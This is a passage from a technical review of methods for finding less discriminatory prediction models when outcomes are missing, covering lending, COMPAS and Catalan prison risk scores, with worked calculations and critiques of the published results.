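$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Y=0,A=1]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\mu(X))\,f(X)\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}[1-\mu(X)\mid A=1]}.$$

A person with a weak file counts as 0.6 of a good borrower, and a person with a strong file counts as 0.9. This gives group 1 an average score of $(0.4\times0.9\times0.1+0.6\times0.6\times0.4)/0.72=0.25$. The same calculation gives 0.143 for group 0. The difference is 0.107, which is the true gap in the first table.

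In general, let $g_i$ be 1 for statistical parity, $\hat\mu(X_i)$ for balance for the positive class and $1-\hat\mu(X_i)$ for balance for the negative class. The fairness term is then

$$s_i=\frac{\beta_{A_i}\,g_i}{\hat p_{A_i}},\qquad \hat p_a=\frac1n\sum_{j:\,A_j=a}g_j.$$

(The paper's main text gives the same denominator for both groups, but its definition of disparity requires a separate one for each.) For measures that condition on the outcome, $\mu$ should be the risk given both the features and the group. If the outcome model leaves out group membership, the formula is correct only if membership adds no information about risk beyond the features.

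Coston and colleagues prove the same guarantee as with full data, provided that the algorithm receives the true risk $\mu(X)$ for everyone. They acknowledge that errors in $\hat\mu$ will affect the bounds. The guarantee also concerns a different loss, the distance between the score and the true risk instead of the distance between the score and the outcome. For half the squared difference, the two are related by

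$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2]=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(\mu(X)-f(X))^2]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\mu(X)(1-\mu(X))].$$

The last term is noise that no model can remove, 0.075 in the example. A benchmark with an ordinary loss of 0.080 therefore has a loss of only 0.005 against the true risks. A 5 per cent tolerance allows the ordinary loss to rise by 0.004 and the loss against the true risks to rise by 0.00025, so the same percentage is 16 times stricter under IE. For the same reason, a lender can't directly use a proprietary benchmark's loss, measured against real outcomes, as the limit for IE.

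### The Commonwealth Bank experiment

Coston and colleagues tried all three treatments on 7,414 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) from July 2017 to July 2019 by people with no earlier relationship with the bank. The bank funded 44.9 per cent of the applications, and 2.0 per cent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The disadvantaged group was applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of Australian regions, according to a census index. They made up 21.7 per cent of applicants but 19.7 per cent of those funded. The researchers aimed to minimise the absolute gap in average predicted risk between applicants from these regions and other applicants.

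Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues simulated outcomes. They used a fifth of the bank's more than 360,000 applications to train two random forests, one to predict funding and one to predict default among funded applicants. They then used the predicted probabilities to draw a synthetic funding decision and a synthetic outcome for each person in the experiment. The training methods used outcomes only for the synthetically funded applicants, but the tests could use everyone's.

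They compared FaiRS with two rivals. Fairlearn, run with its grid search, offers no correction for missing outcomes and so trained on known cases only. Target-Fair Covariate Shift (TFCS) also learns from funded applicants, but it gives more weight to those who resemble unfunded ones and adds a penalty for unfairness. On the 2,508 test applicants, funded and unfunded together:

- FaiRS with RIE or IE had smaller disparities than the corresponding benchmarks, with about the same AUC.
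- It also had smaller disparities than TFCS at comparable performance. Coston and colleagues suggest that TFCS got stuck in a local minimum.
- The RIE and IE models had a higher AUC than every model trained on known cases only. Just one of those models, from Fairlearn, had a smaller disparity.

Testing on funded applicants alone understated the disparities of all the methods and overstated the AUC of TFCS and of the models trained on known cases. It also made the models trained on known cases look about as good as RIE and IE on squared error, although they were worse on the full population.

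The FaiRS model mentioned earlier, which had a smaller disparity than its benchmark in training but a larger one on the test data, was trained only on funded applicants, whose outcomes are known. Coston and colleagues attribute the reversal to generalisation error, which is plausible because a training set of 4,906 applications contains only about 2,200 funded ones, with perhaps 430 from disadvantaged regions. But the reversal could also occur because the search minimises disparity only among funded applicants, and disparity among all applicants can rise as a result. Comparing the disparity among funded applicants in the training data with that among funded applicants in the test data would distinguish between the two explanations.

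At a 1 per cent loss tolerance, this version lowered the 75th percentile of predicted risk in disadvantaged regions, which could give more people there access to credit. The reduction was smaller with RIE and IE, whose benchmarks already gave this group lower scores.

The experiment favours the imputation methods in two ways. The synthetic decisions depend only on recorded features, so the first assumption holds by construction. A random forest also generated the true risks, and another with the same settings estimated them, which is probably easier than estimating real default risk. The results show that the corrections can work when their assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold at CommBank.

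Two details of the set-up are also odd. When training the default model, Coston and colleagues sampled repaid loans at a hundredth of the rate at which they sampled defaults. Unless they rescaled the probabilities afterwards, far more than 2 per cent of the simulated applicants defaulted. The supplement also gives each TFCS weight as the larger of the estimated funding probability and 50, which would be 50 for everyone. The intended weight is probably the inverse of the probability, capped at 50. If the code matches the printed formula, TFCS ran without any correction for selection, and the comparison with it is not very informative.

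### When decisions depend on something unrecorded

A loan officer may notice something in an interview, or an applicant may turn down the bank's offer after getting a better one elsewhere. If such things predict default, unfunded applicants have a different risk from funded ones with the same file, and no amount of data on funded loans reveals the difference. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the assumption of no difference with a limit on its size. Let $\mu_1(x)$ be the risk among funded applicants with features $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ the share who are not funded, and $\delta(x)$ the extra risk of those who are not. The risk over everyone is then

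$$\mu(x)=\mu_1(x)+\pi_0(x)\,\delta(x).$$

One way to limit $\delta$ is to assume that unfunded applicants are between $\underline\Gamma$ and $\overline\Gamma$ times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. With limits of 1 and 1.5, the risk in the earlier example is between 0.40 and 0.58 for weak files and between 0.100 and 0.105 for strong files. The average risk could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.39 in group 1 and from 0.16 to 0.20 in group 0. The risk is more uncertain in the group with more rejections, so the disparity in any measure that depends on outcomes is uncertain too.

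Other data can supply the limits. A lender can use a proxy outcome, such as default on a credit card, which it may see even for people whose loan it refused. It can also use random assignment of files to loan officers. If a lenient officer funds 80 per cent of weak files, and 28 per cent of all the officer's weak files are funded and end in default, the risk for weak files must be between 0.28 and 0.48. Because the assignment was random, these limits also apply to the weak files that went to stricter officers.

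Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 CommBank applications, about a third of them funded. They built a cautious score that gave each applicant the highest default risk possible if unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching from an ordinary score to this one would change the decision for 10.1 per cent of all applicants.

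Assuming no unrecorded factors, an ordinary score was less accurate for people on lower incomes, with a mean squared error of 0.169 below the median income and 0.136 above it. The ranges for the two groups start to overlap when $\overline\Gamma$ reaches 1.69, so anyone denying the disparity would have to argue that unfunded applicants could be at least that much riskier. The extra risk would also have to be distributed so that it raises the error for the higher-income group relative to the lower-income group.

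There are reasons to be careful with that figure. The analysis set $\underline\Gamma=1$, which assumes that unfunded applicants are no safer than funded ones, but people who turned down an offer because they found a cheaper loan elsewhere may well be safer. The errors are also surprisingly large, given that with a default rate of 2 per cent, a score of 0.02 for everyone would produce a mean squared error of about 0.02. The score probably came from data rebalanced to contain more defaults, in which case part of the difference between income groups may reflect inflated scores.

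### Testing whether a better algorithm exists

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative when some outcomes are missing. A less discriminatory alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, have no larger a gap between the groups, and improve at least one of these measures. FaiRS limits only the average loss, so one of its models could have a smaller gap but fail this definition because it is less accurate for one group. Liu and colleagues also consider every possible rule based on the recorded features, whereas FaiRS searches a chosen class of models.

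The first result makes no assumption about how the lender chose whom to fund. It covers yes-or-no predictions, with the error rate as the loss and statistical parity as the fairness measure. It treats the existing algorithm's prediction as correct for everyone whose outcome is missing. This is the worst case for a challenger, because every disagreement about an unfunded person then counts as the challenger's mistake. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 applicants, a challenger corrects 50 mistakes among the funded members, makes 10 new ones, and changes the prediction for 30 unfunded members. It makes at least $50-10-30=10$ fewer mistakes than the existing algorithm, whatever the missing outcomes are.

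Liu and colleagues show how to calculate the largest reduction in error that some rule can guarantee for both groups without widening the gap. If this reduction is positive, a single rule achieves it whatever the missing outcomes are. If it is zero, the existing algorithm has no less discriminatory alternative under at least one possible set of missing outcomes.

This guarantee is hard to obtain when a lender rejects many people. Changing the prediction for one kind of file is certain to reduce a group's errors only if the existing algorithm is known to be wrong about more than half of the group's applicants with that file, including those whose outcomes are missing. CommBank funded less than half of its applications, so only files with above-average funding rates could meet this condition. The result also requires every kind of file to have some funded applicants with each outcome, so it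 doesn't apply when a lender uses a strict cut-off for funding.

The second result is a statistical test, and it brings back the assumptions that funding depends only on recorded features and that everyone has some chance of it. Each funded applicant then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so someone with a weak file and a 10 per cent chance of funding counts ten times. Let $e_0(a)$ and $e_1(a)$ be the two groups' losses under algorithm $a$, let $d(a)$ be the gap, and let stars mark the existing algorithm's values. The null hypothesis is that no less discriminatory alternative exists, which is equivalent to

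$$\min_{q}\Bigl[q_0e_0^*+q_1e_1^*+|q_2|\,|d^*|-\min_a\bigl(q_0e_0(a)+q_1e_1(a)+q_2d(a)\bigr)\Bigr]=0,$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ cannot be negative and the three weights have a fixed overall length. The inner minimum is the model player's problem in FaiRS, with the weights in the role of the multipliers. If the existing algorithm is the best possible for some set of weights, with $q_2$ taking the same sign as its gap, the bracket is zero and no alternative beats it on every count.

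The test estimates this quantity and rejects the null hypothesis if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which it sets by repeatedly reweighting the data at random. When the null hypothesis is true, the existing algorithm is itself the best rule for some weights, so the sampling errors in the two parts of the bracket cancel and the usual theory no longer applies. Liu and colleagues avoid this by randomly giving each applicant a weight of 0.5 in one part and 1.5 in the other. In large samples, the test's rate of wrongly reporting an alternative then stays at or below the chosen error rate. However, the random weights reduce the test's power to detect small improvements, and two analysts with the same data could reach different results.

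Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that a better algorithm exists, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample is too small. If loan officers used unrecorded information about risk, even rejecting the null hypothesis could be a mistake. Liu and colleagues are working on software, applications to real data, and a test that drops the assumption about how applicants were chosen.

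## How much disparity has the search removed on real data?

Searches for the least disparate model have removed from about a tenth of the gap between groups to all of it. The reductions are largest when the benchmark is easy to beat or when the search can set each person's prediction separately. They may shrink or vanish on new cases, because the smallest gap found in a search is partly due to chance.

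### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS draws on up to 137 features, while the logistic regressions that Coston and colleagues compared it with use only age and prior offences, including squared terms. The data were the news organisation ProPublica's records of 7,214 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among models within 1 per cent of COMPAS's training loss, the searches found these lowest and highest signed gaps, measured on the test data:

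| Groups compared | Measure | Lowest | Highest | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Statistical parity | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Black and white | Balance for the positive class | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Black and white | Balance for the negative class | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |
| Under 25 and older | Statistical parity | −0.296 | 0.433 | 0.173 |
| Under 25 and older | Balance for the positive class | −0.207 | 0.260 | 0.101 |
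| Under 25 and older | Balance for the negative class | −0.040 | 0.329 | 0.200 |

A positive number means Black or younger defendants had the higher average risk score. Every standard error is at most 0.022 except that of the −0.040 figure, which is 0.038.

On every racial measure, some model had a much smaller gap than COMPAS and a slightly lower test loss. The models' statistical parity gaps range from negative to positive, so using the model at the low end two thirds of the time and the model at the high end one third of the time would remove that gap. The smallest gaps for the positive and negative classes were 69 and 75 per cent smaller than COMPAS's.

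The age ranges are much wider, and COMPAS falls inside all three. This is probably because age is an input to the models and race isn't. A model can raise or lower young defendants' scores directly, but it can change the racial gap only through age and prior offences.

### Is there a floor under the other two racial gaps?

Since the ranges for the positive and negative classes stay above zero, Coston and colleagues suggest that eliminating those gaps may be impossible without harming performance. Prior offences may explain this limit in this class of models. If, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had longer records than white defendants, a model that raises scores for prior offences will tend to give the Black defendants higher scores. A model that ignored prior offences would avoid this but lose accuracy, and with only two features it would have few other ways to compensate.

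But the audit's own numbers don't fit together. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the shares of Black and white defendants who reoffended, let $\text{gap}_+$ and $\text{gap}_-$ be the gaps in the positive and negative classes, and let $m$ be how much higher the model scores white reoffenders than white non-reoffenders, on average. For any model,

$$\text{statistical parity gap}=r_1\,\text{gap}_+ +(1-r_1)\,\text{gap}_- +(r_1-r_0)\,m.$$

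The last term is positive for any useful model, because recorded reoffending in these data was higher among Black defendants. The statistical parity gap must therefore be larger than at least one of the other two gaps. This holds for COMPAS, whose statistical parity gap of 0.194 is larger than both 0.156 and 0.174. By the same formula, the model with a statistical parity gap of −0.060 must have a gap below −0.060 in at least one of the two classes, but the lowest gaps reported for those classes are 0.049 and 0.044.

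Unless there is a misprint, at least one of those two searches missed a good model that the statistical parity search had already found. Mixing that model with the one reported as the minimum would bring the gap on the missed search's measure to zero within the loss limit. The age results have the same problem: the lowest statistical parity gap is −0.296, but neither class has a reported gap below −0.207. This fits the earlier evidence that some of the searches stopped too soon. One of the two racial gaps may still have a minimum above zero, but the audit does not show which one or how large that minimum is.

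### Was COMPAS's disparity unjustified?

Coston and colleagues call COMPAS's disparity "unjustified," meaning that competing models would reduce it without compromising performance. This claim holds up fairly well for the released defendants in these data, because it requires only one model with a similar loss and a smaller gap, and the search produced several.

The finding that COMPAS had a larger racial gap than any good model depends much more on the choice of class. COMPAS performs as well as itself, so in any class that included it, the highest statistical parity gap among good models would be at least 0.194. The result therefore applies to models based on age and prior offences, but not to all models that perform as well as COMPAS. A looser tolerance could also raise the maximum.

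The data omit defendants who stayed in jail, so nobody can tell how COMPAS or its rivals would perform on them. The audit also treats released defendants alike however long they had spent in jail, which assumes that jail time doesn't affect reoffending. Coston and colleagues defend this assumption by citing an earlier audit that allowed for such effects and reached equivalent conclusions.

The audit is also limited because it compares average scores. Moving every COMPAS score halfway towards 0.5 would cut the statistical parity gap from 0.194 to 0.097 without changing anyone's rank or any decision made at a cut-off of 0.5. This kind of compression could explain part of the reduction in the audit, but not the model with the reversed gap, because compression never changes the gap's sign. To find out whether fewer Black defendants would be labelled high risk, one would have to compare the models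 at the cut-offs that courts use.

### Smaller gains against a stronger benchmark

A benchmark that simple models can beat leaves the search a lot of room. Coston and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the benchmark was the most accurate linear regression they could fit. The task was to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and the disparity was the difference in average prediction between communities with a white majority and the rest. On the held-out half of the data, the results were:

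| Model | Test loss | Absolute gap | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.0101 | 0.339 | |
| FaiRS, 1 per cent tolerance | 0.0103 | 0.299 | 12% |
| FaiRS, 5 per cent tolerance | 0.0105 | 0.286 | 16% |
| FaiRS, 10 per cent tolerance | 0.0108 | 0.266 | 22% |

Over half of the total reduction came from the first 1 per cent of tolerance. These gains are smaller than those in the COMPAS audit, but probably closer to what a firm with a well-tuned model could expect if it kept the same features and model class.

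The 2018 experiments by Agarwal and colleagues looked more encouraging, although they fixed the disparity and minimised error. They used four data sets, with a quarter of each held out for testing:

- Adult (48,842 people), predicting an income above $50,000, with groups defined by sex or by sex and race together
- ProPublica's COMPAS data (7,918), predicting reoffending, with groups defined by race
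- a study of law students (20,649), predicting who would pass the bar exam, with groups defined by race
- the Dutch census (60,420), predicting who had a prestigious occupation, with groups defined by sex

With both logistic regression and boosted decision trees, the method removed most or all of the disparity on most of these data sets with little effect on test error. The exception was the Dutch census, where error had the largest relative increase, possibly because the outcome was more closely tied to sex and removing the disparity would mean changing more correct predictions. Agarwal and colleagues let every model use the protected attribute as a feature to make the comparison with rival methods fair. A lender that can't use race or sex when scoring applicants may find the trade-off less favourable.

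### How much does searching add to a random draw?

Dai and colleagues measured how much less fair a randomly drawn good model is than the fairest one, using German Credit (1,000 records), Adult (46,443) and Heritage Health (184,308). They estimated each person's probability of a positive outcome, then represented each model as the list of people for whom its prediction differs from the most accurate one. This makes it easy to calculate how much accuracy each change loses.

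Switching the prediction for someone with a 55 per cent chance of repaying lowers the chance of being right from 55 to 45 per cent, which adds 0.1 expected mistakes. The same switch for someone with a 90 per cent chance of repaying adds 0.8. Among 1,000 people, a tolerance of 0.4 percentage points allows four extra expected mistakes, or 40 switches at 0.1 each. If all 40 people were in a group of 200, that group's approval rate would move by 20 points. The search for the smallest gap therefore switches the predictions that add the fewest expected mistakes in each group and looks for the best split of switches between the groups.

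On German Credit and Health, the search removed the statistical parity gap entirely while lowering accuracy by less than half a point. On Adult, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Random draws did much worse. On German Credit, even with a tolerance of two points, only one draw in 40 cut the gap by 46 per cent or more. The fairest of 40 draws would have about a 64 per cent chance of doing that well.

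For German Credit, the formula in Dai and colleagues' paper gives roughly $10^{79}$ models at a tolerance of one point and $10^{111}$ at two. But the extra models help random search less than their number suggests. In a large data set the switches are almost independent, so their effects on the gap average out and most draws have similar gaps. Other things being equal, the spread of gaps is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it would be about 14 times narrower for Health than for German Credit. Random draws from the full set indeed did little to reduce the gap on Health. Drawing only from logistic regressions worked better there, presumably because changing a regression's settings shifts many predictions together.

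The deliberate search also changes whose predictions switch. At a tolerance of 0.4 points on German Credit, random draws switched the predictions of 6.2 per cent of women and 5.1 per cent of men. The model that removed the gap switched 11.6 per cent of women and 3.3 per cent of men. Women were the smaller group, so each switch among them changed the gap more than a switch among men did.

Dai and colleagues included models that ordinary training may never produce. They also measured disparity from estimated probabilities instead of observed outcomes, so the results depend on those estimates. Estimating the probabilities with XGBoost instead of logistic regression made no notable difference. To check whether the results generalise, the published version adds an experiment on Adult that uses separate parts of the data to estimate the probabilities, set the decision thresholds and measure disparity.

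### A prison risk score in Catalonia

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a June 2026 study by Singh and Castillo, reports less favorable results on new cases. It examines RisCanvi, a risk score that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo worked with justice department researchers to turn the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm, and used it to label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. They then trained simple scoring models with whole-number weights and searched for models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They used an integer programming solver for the search, so the results are evidence about searching for good models in general, not about exponentiated gradient.

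The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups, in percentage points. The searched models had an error tolerance of one point.

| | False positives, training | False negatives, training | False positives, test | False negatives, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring model | 30.1 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Searched models, lowest score for each person | 14.2 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

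In training, the search seemed to cut the largest gap by about 16 points. On the test data, the gap in false negatives was no smaller than the ordinary model's, and the gap in false positives was only two points smaller, which is about how much the ordinary model's test gap varied between random seeds. The ordinary model's gap had mostly disappeared on the test data without any search, perhaps because people released in 2019 differed from those released earlier. The searched models did not get worse on new data.

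Even the 0.5 is less precise than it looks. Women made up under 4 per cent of all releases, which suggests that the test set included about 70 women, perhaps 50 of whom did not return to prison. One more false alarm among those 50 would raise women's false alarm rate by two percentage points.

The study is mainly about arbitrariness, meaning that a person's prediction depends on which of several equally good models the prison uses. Singh and Castillo collected 78 good models with similar gaps. On average, two of these models made the same prediction for 91 per cent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of people, even though their weights differed a lot. Most disagreements were over people close to the cut-off.

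To settle the disagreements, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the ordinary scoring model, this raised test accuracy from 64.6 to 71.2 per cent. It cut false positives from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent but raised false negatives from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people who did and did not reoffend, rose only from 70.0 to 70.6 per cent. Most of the change is therefore a shift towards leniency, which helps overall accuracy because most people did not reoffend.

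### Why the smallest measured gap is too small

Suppose that 100 yes-or-no models all have a true gap of 0.10 between a small protected group and a very large group. Each model approves half of the protected group. Sampling error makes some of the measured gaps too large and others too small, and a developer who keeps the smallest is likely to keep one that is too small. If the errors are independent, the smallest of 100 estimates is on average about 2.5 standard errors below the truth:

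| Protected group members in the data | Standard error of the gap | Average smallest measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.050 | −0.025 |

With 100 group members, the search appears to have closed the gap even though all the models are equally disparate. Real candidates share most of their predictions, so their errors are not independent and this false reduction is smaller. If any two models disagree about one person in ten, the average drop for 100 members is about 0.056 instead of 0.125, still more than half of the true gap. The false reduction is larger for measures that condition on the outcome, because they use only part of the group.

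*Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats this kind of selection within one fairness measure as a form of p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the most favourable one. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that evaluating the same model in different ways can also produce very different values of a fairness measure. A developer should therefore choose the groups, the measure and any exclusions before looking at the results.

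Held-out data remove selection bias only if nobody uses them to choose the model. The COMPAS and crime figures come from test data, so selecting a model on the training data doesn't inflate them. But a developer who compares 50 models on a test set and keeps the best needs data on a third set of people to measure the final gap, because the test set was used in the search.

The third set also has to be large enough. Measuring the benchmark and the new model on the same people works best, because predictions on which the models agree cancel out. Even then, if the two models disagree about one person in ten and the third set contains 400 members of the protected group, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 0.016. A developer could not reliably distinguish a reduction of less than about three percentage points from no reduction.

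## How does it compare with other ways of searching the same set?

Exponentiated gradient works with any learner that accepts weighted examples, and it usually needs tens or hundreds of training runs. Its main drawbacks are that it returns a mixture of models and that it can't rule out a better one unless the learner finds the exact best response. Other methods avoid one or both of these drawbacks, but they handle fewer kinds of model, need more computation or have weaker guarantees.

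### Integer programming

In their 2024 paper, Gillis and colleagues object to FaiRS because a lender couldn't deploy a model that gives the same applicant different answers. They search instead for a single linear classifier, which approves applicant $i$ if a weighted sum of features, $w\cdot x_i$, is at least zero. In their lending tests, they minimise the gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused, with separate limits on the overall share of good borrowers refused and the share of defaulters approved.

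To count mistakes exactly, give each person a variable $m_i$ that is 1 if the classifier is wrong about them and 0 otherwise. Let $\tilde y_i$ be $+1$ for someone who repaid and $-1$ for someone who defaulted. Two constraints tie $m_i$ to the weights:

$$M m_i\ \ge\ \gamma-\tilde y_i\,(w\cdot x_i),\qquad M(1-m_i)\ \ge\ \tilde y_i\,(w\cdot x_i),$$

where $M$ is a large constant and $\gamma$ a tiny margin, such as 0.0001. If the weighted sum is on the wrong side of zero, the first constraint forces $m_i$ to be 1. If it is clearly on the right side, the second forces $m_i$ to be 0. Error rates are then sums of the $m_i$, so the gap and both limits are linear, and a standard integer programming solver can handle the problem.

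Gillis and colleagues include only the first constraint in their paper. As Langlade, Ferry and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets* (2025), this is enough for minimising mistakes but not for minimising disparity. Without the second constraint, a solver can shrink the reported gap by recording mistakes in the better-treated group that the model did not make. The published code may include the second constraint, but an auditor should recalculate the gap from the model's actual predictions.

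The solver starts by letting the $m_i$ be fractions, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the gap. It then splits the problem into cases, such as $m_1=0$ and $m_1=1$, and drops any case whose lower bound is above the gap of the best classifier found so far. If it runs out of time, it still reports the best classifier it found and a lower bound on the gap for all the others. Suppose the lender's model has a gap of 12 points, the best classifier found has a gap of 5, and the lower bound is 3. The auditor has found a less disparate model and proved that no linear classifier within the limits has a gap below 3 on these data. If the lower bound reaches 12, or no classifier meets the limits, the auditor has proved that no less disparate linear model exists within the limits on these data.

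Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three data sets, with logistic regressions and random forests as the lender's model. Some audits also simulated a tightening of credit or a fall in repayment rates. With a limit of one hour each, the solver found a less disparate model in all 18 and proved it optimal in 14. The table shows the audits of logistic regression under ordinary conditions, in per cent, with the lender's model first and the new one second:

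| Data | Gap, audit data | Gap, test data | False positive rate, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans (10,459 people) | 13.9 → 3.3 | 10.2 → 2.3 | 11.6 → 12.6 |
| German Credit (1,000) | 12.3 → 0.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 | 34.4 → 62.3 |
| Income (32,561) | 0.9 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 4.3 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

The gap is between men and women in the German and income data, and between people with thin credit files and everyone else in the FICO data. In the two loan data sets, a false positive is someone who is approved for a loan but defaults.

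The gap shrank on the test data in 15 of the 18 audits, but the new models met the error limits much less reliably. In all 12 audits on the FICO and German data, the new model approved a larger share of defaulters in the test data than the lender's model did. The German audit set had only 200 people and 56 features, so a linear model could fit it very closely, and solving the training problem exactly does not prevent overfitting. The model in the table refused no good borrowers in the audit data but 21 per cent of them in the test data.

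One of the refutations also looks wrong. Gillis and colleagues say their results refute the claim that a linear model could do better than the random forest on the German data. Under ordinary conditions, the linear model they found approved 49.2 per cent of defaulters, compared with the forest's 47.5 per cent. But their audit of logistic regression had already produced a linear model that had no gap, refused no good borrowers and approved only 28.8 per cent of defaulters. If both audits used the same 200 people, as the figures suggest, that model easily meets the limits set by the forest.

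### The range of disparities among simple models

Langlade and colleagues use integer programming to find the lowest and highest disparity among good models of limited size. They first find the lowest possible error in the class, then minimise and maximise the signed gap subject to limits on error and size. They apply this to scoring systems, which are linear classifiers with a few whole-number weights, and to decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge.

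They argue that earlier methods, including FaiRS, understate the range of disparities because they limit a smooth loss, such as logistic loss, instead of the number of mistakes. This criticism is fair if only the yes-or-no decisions matter, but a lender that uses the scores themselves, for instance to set interest rates, may well want to limit a loss that depends on the scores.

Their tolerance is a fraction of the difference between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the more common outcome. If those errors are 15 and 25 per cent, a 20 per cent tolerance allows an error of 17 per cent. The main experiments used random samples of only 500 people. Each solver run had 16 processor threads and a one-hour limit, and all runs reached a proven optimum after at most five restarts.

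The ranges below, averaged over five samples, are for scoring systems that predict default among credit card customers in Taiwan. A negative number means the model predicts default more often for women than for men.

| Non-zero weights allowed | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 10% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.236 to 0.137 |
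| 9 | no such model | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.124 to −0.009 | −0.176 to 0.053 |

Simpler models leave much less room to reduce disparity. On the COMPAS data, Langlade and colleagues found that scoring systems with five weights gave Black defendants a rate of predicted reoffending at least 18.7 percentage points higher on average, even at a 20 per cent tolerance. Decision diagrams, a richer class, had wider ranges of disparity. With seven nodes and a 1 per cent tolerance, the range for the credit card data was −0.279 to 0.193.

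Langlade and colleagues conclude from the second row of the table that, with nine weights and a tolerance of 10 per cent or less, discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" in these data. Their own figures show that this is not true of every sample. The −0.009 is an average of five maxima with a standard deviation of 0.108. If none of the five were positive, the standard deviation could be no more than about 0.02, so at least one sample must have contained a good model that predicted default more often for men. Each certificate covers only the 500 people in its own sample, and the results differ between samples.

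### Listing every small tree

For small decision trees, one can list every good model and calculate its disparity. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues do this with the SORTD algorithm, which produces the trees in order from best to worst (*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, 2025).

SORTD uses the fact that a tree's mistakes are the sum of the mistakes in its left and right branches. Suppose the best left branches make 10 and 14 mistakes, and the best right branches make 20, 21 and 27. The best tree makes $10+20=30$ mistakes. The next best must replace either the left or the right branch with its runner-up, giving 34 or 31, so SORTD returns the tree with 31 and keeps the one with 34 in a queue. It builds the branches the same way, only when it needs them, so it never has to construct the trees beyond the point where the user stops.

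Once the list exists, finding the least disparate tree takes no further optimisation. The user calculates each tree's gap from its predictions and picks the smallest. This also works for measures that FaiRS can't handle, such as the ratio of approval rates or predictive parity. If the user instead wants the best tree with a gap below some limit, they pick the first one on the list that meets it.

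Arslan and colleagues measured the gap between groups in true positive rates for the ten million best trees of depth four on several data sets. On COMPAS, giving up 0.5 per cent of accuracy cut the gap from 7 to 2.5 per cent. On a bank marketing data set, some trees had no gap, while on Adult every tree had a gap of at least 2 per cent.

That last figure isn't a true minimum for trees of depth four, partly because the list stops at ten million trees and partly because of how SORTD chooses predictions. With its standard settings, each leaf predicts the more common outcome among the people in it. If 52 of the 100 people in a leaf failed to repay, predicting repayment for that leaf would add only four mistakes but change 100 predictions, which could close much of a gap. The standard list leaves out trees like this, although FaiRS can find them by changing the weights. Proving that no better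 tree exists would require a list that includes both possible predictions for every leaf.

The ranking also adds a penalty to the error rate for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.001, this can add up to 0.016 to the error of a tree of depth four. A search for every such tree with an error of up to 0.210 therefore has to continue until the penalised score reaches 0.226.

SORTD is fast for small trees. On 30 standard data sets, it listed up to a million trees in under ten seconds in most cases, even at depth five, and was up to a hundred times faster than the previous best method. But it accepts only yes-or-no features, and the number of good trees can exceed $10^{12}$ with ten features and a depth of four. In ten of the data sets, the list reached a million trees at tolerances ranging from 10 to 58 per cent. Full enumeration is therefore often feasible for small trees at the tolerances of a few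 per cent that lenders discuss, but not for the boosted ensembles of hundreds of trees that many lenders would like to use.

### Retraining until it stops paying

The simplest search is to train many models with different random seeds or data splits, discard the inaccurate ones and keep the least disparate. It works with any learner and returns an ordinary model, but it has no obvious stopping point. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule.

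The firm first sets $\gamma$, the smallest expected reduction in the gap that justifies training one more model. This is the cost of training a model divided by the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one unit. Let $u_t$ be the smallest gap among the first $t$ models. The expected gain from the next model is the chance that it beats $u_t$, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. Since a gap can't go below zero, the improvement is at most $u_t$. For the chance of beating it, Hays and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never exceeds

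$$\bar p_t=1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

for any $t$ from 2 onwards. The firm stops when $u_t\,\bar p_t<\gamma$.

The proof imagines a gambler who bets, before each model, that it won't be among the best share $\theta$ of all the models the procedure could produce. A win multiplies the stake by $1/(1-\theta)$ and a loss wipes it out, so the bet is fair. Let $V_t$ be the share of possible models that would beat the best one so far. After $t$ models, a stake of 1 has grown to $(1-\theta)^{-t}$ if $\theta\le V_t$, and is gone otherwise. Spreading the stake evenly over every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 gives the gambler

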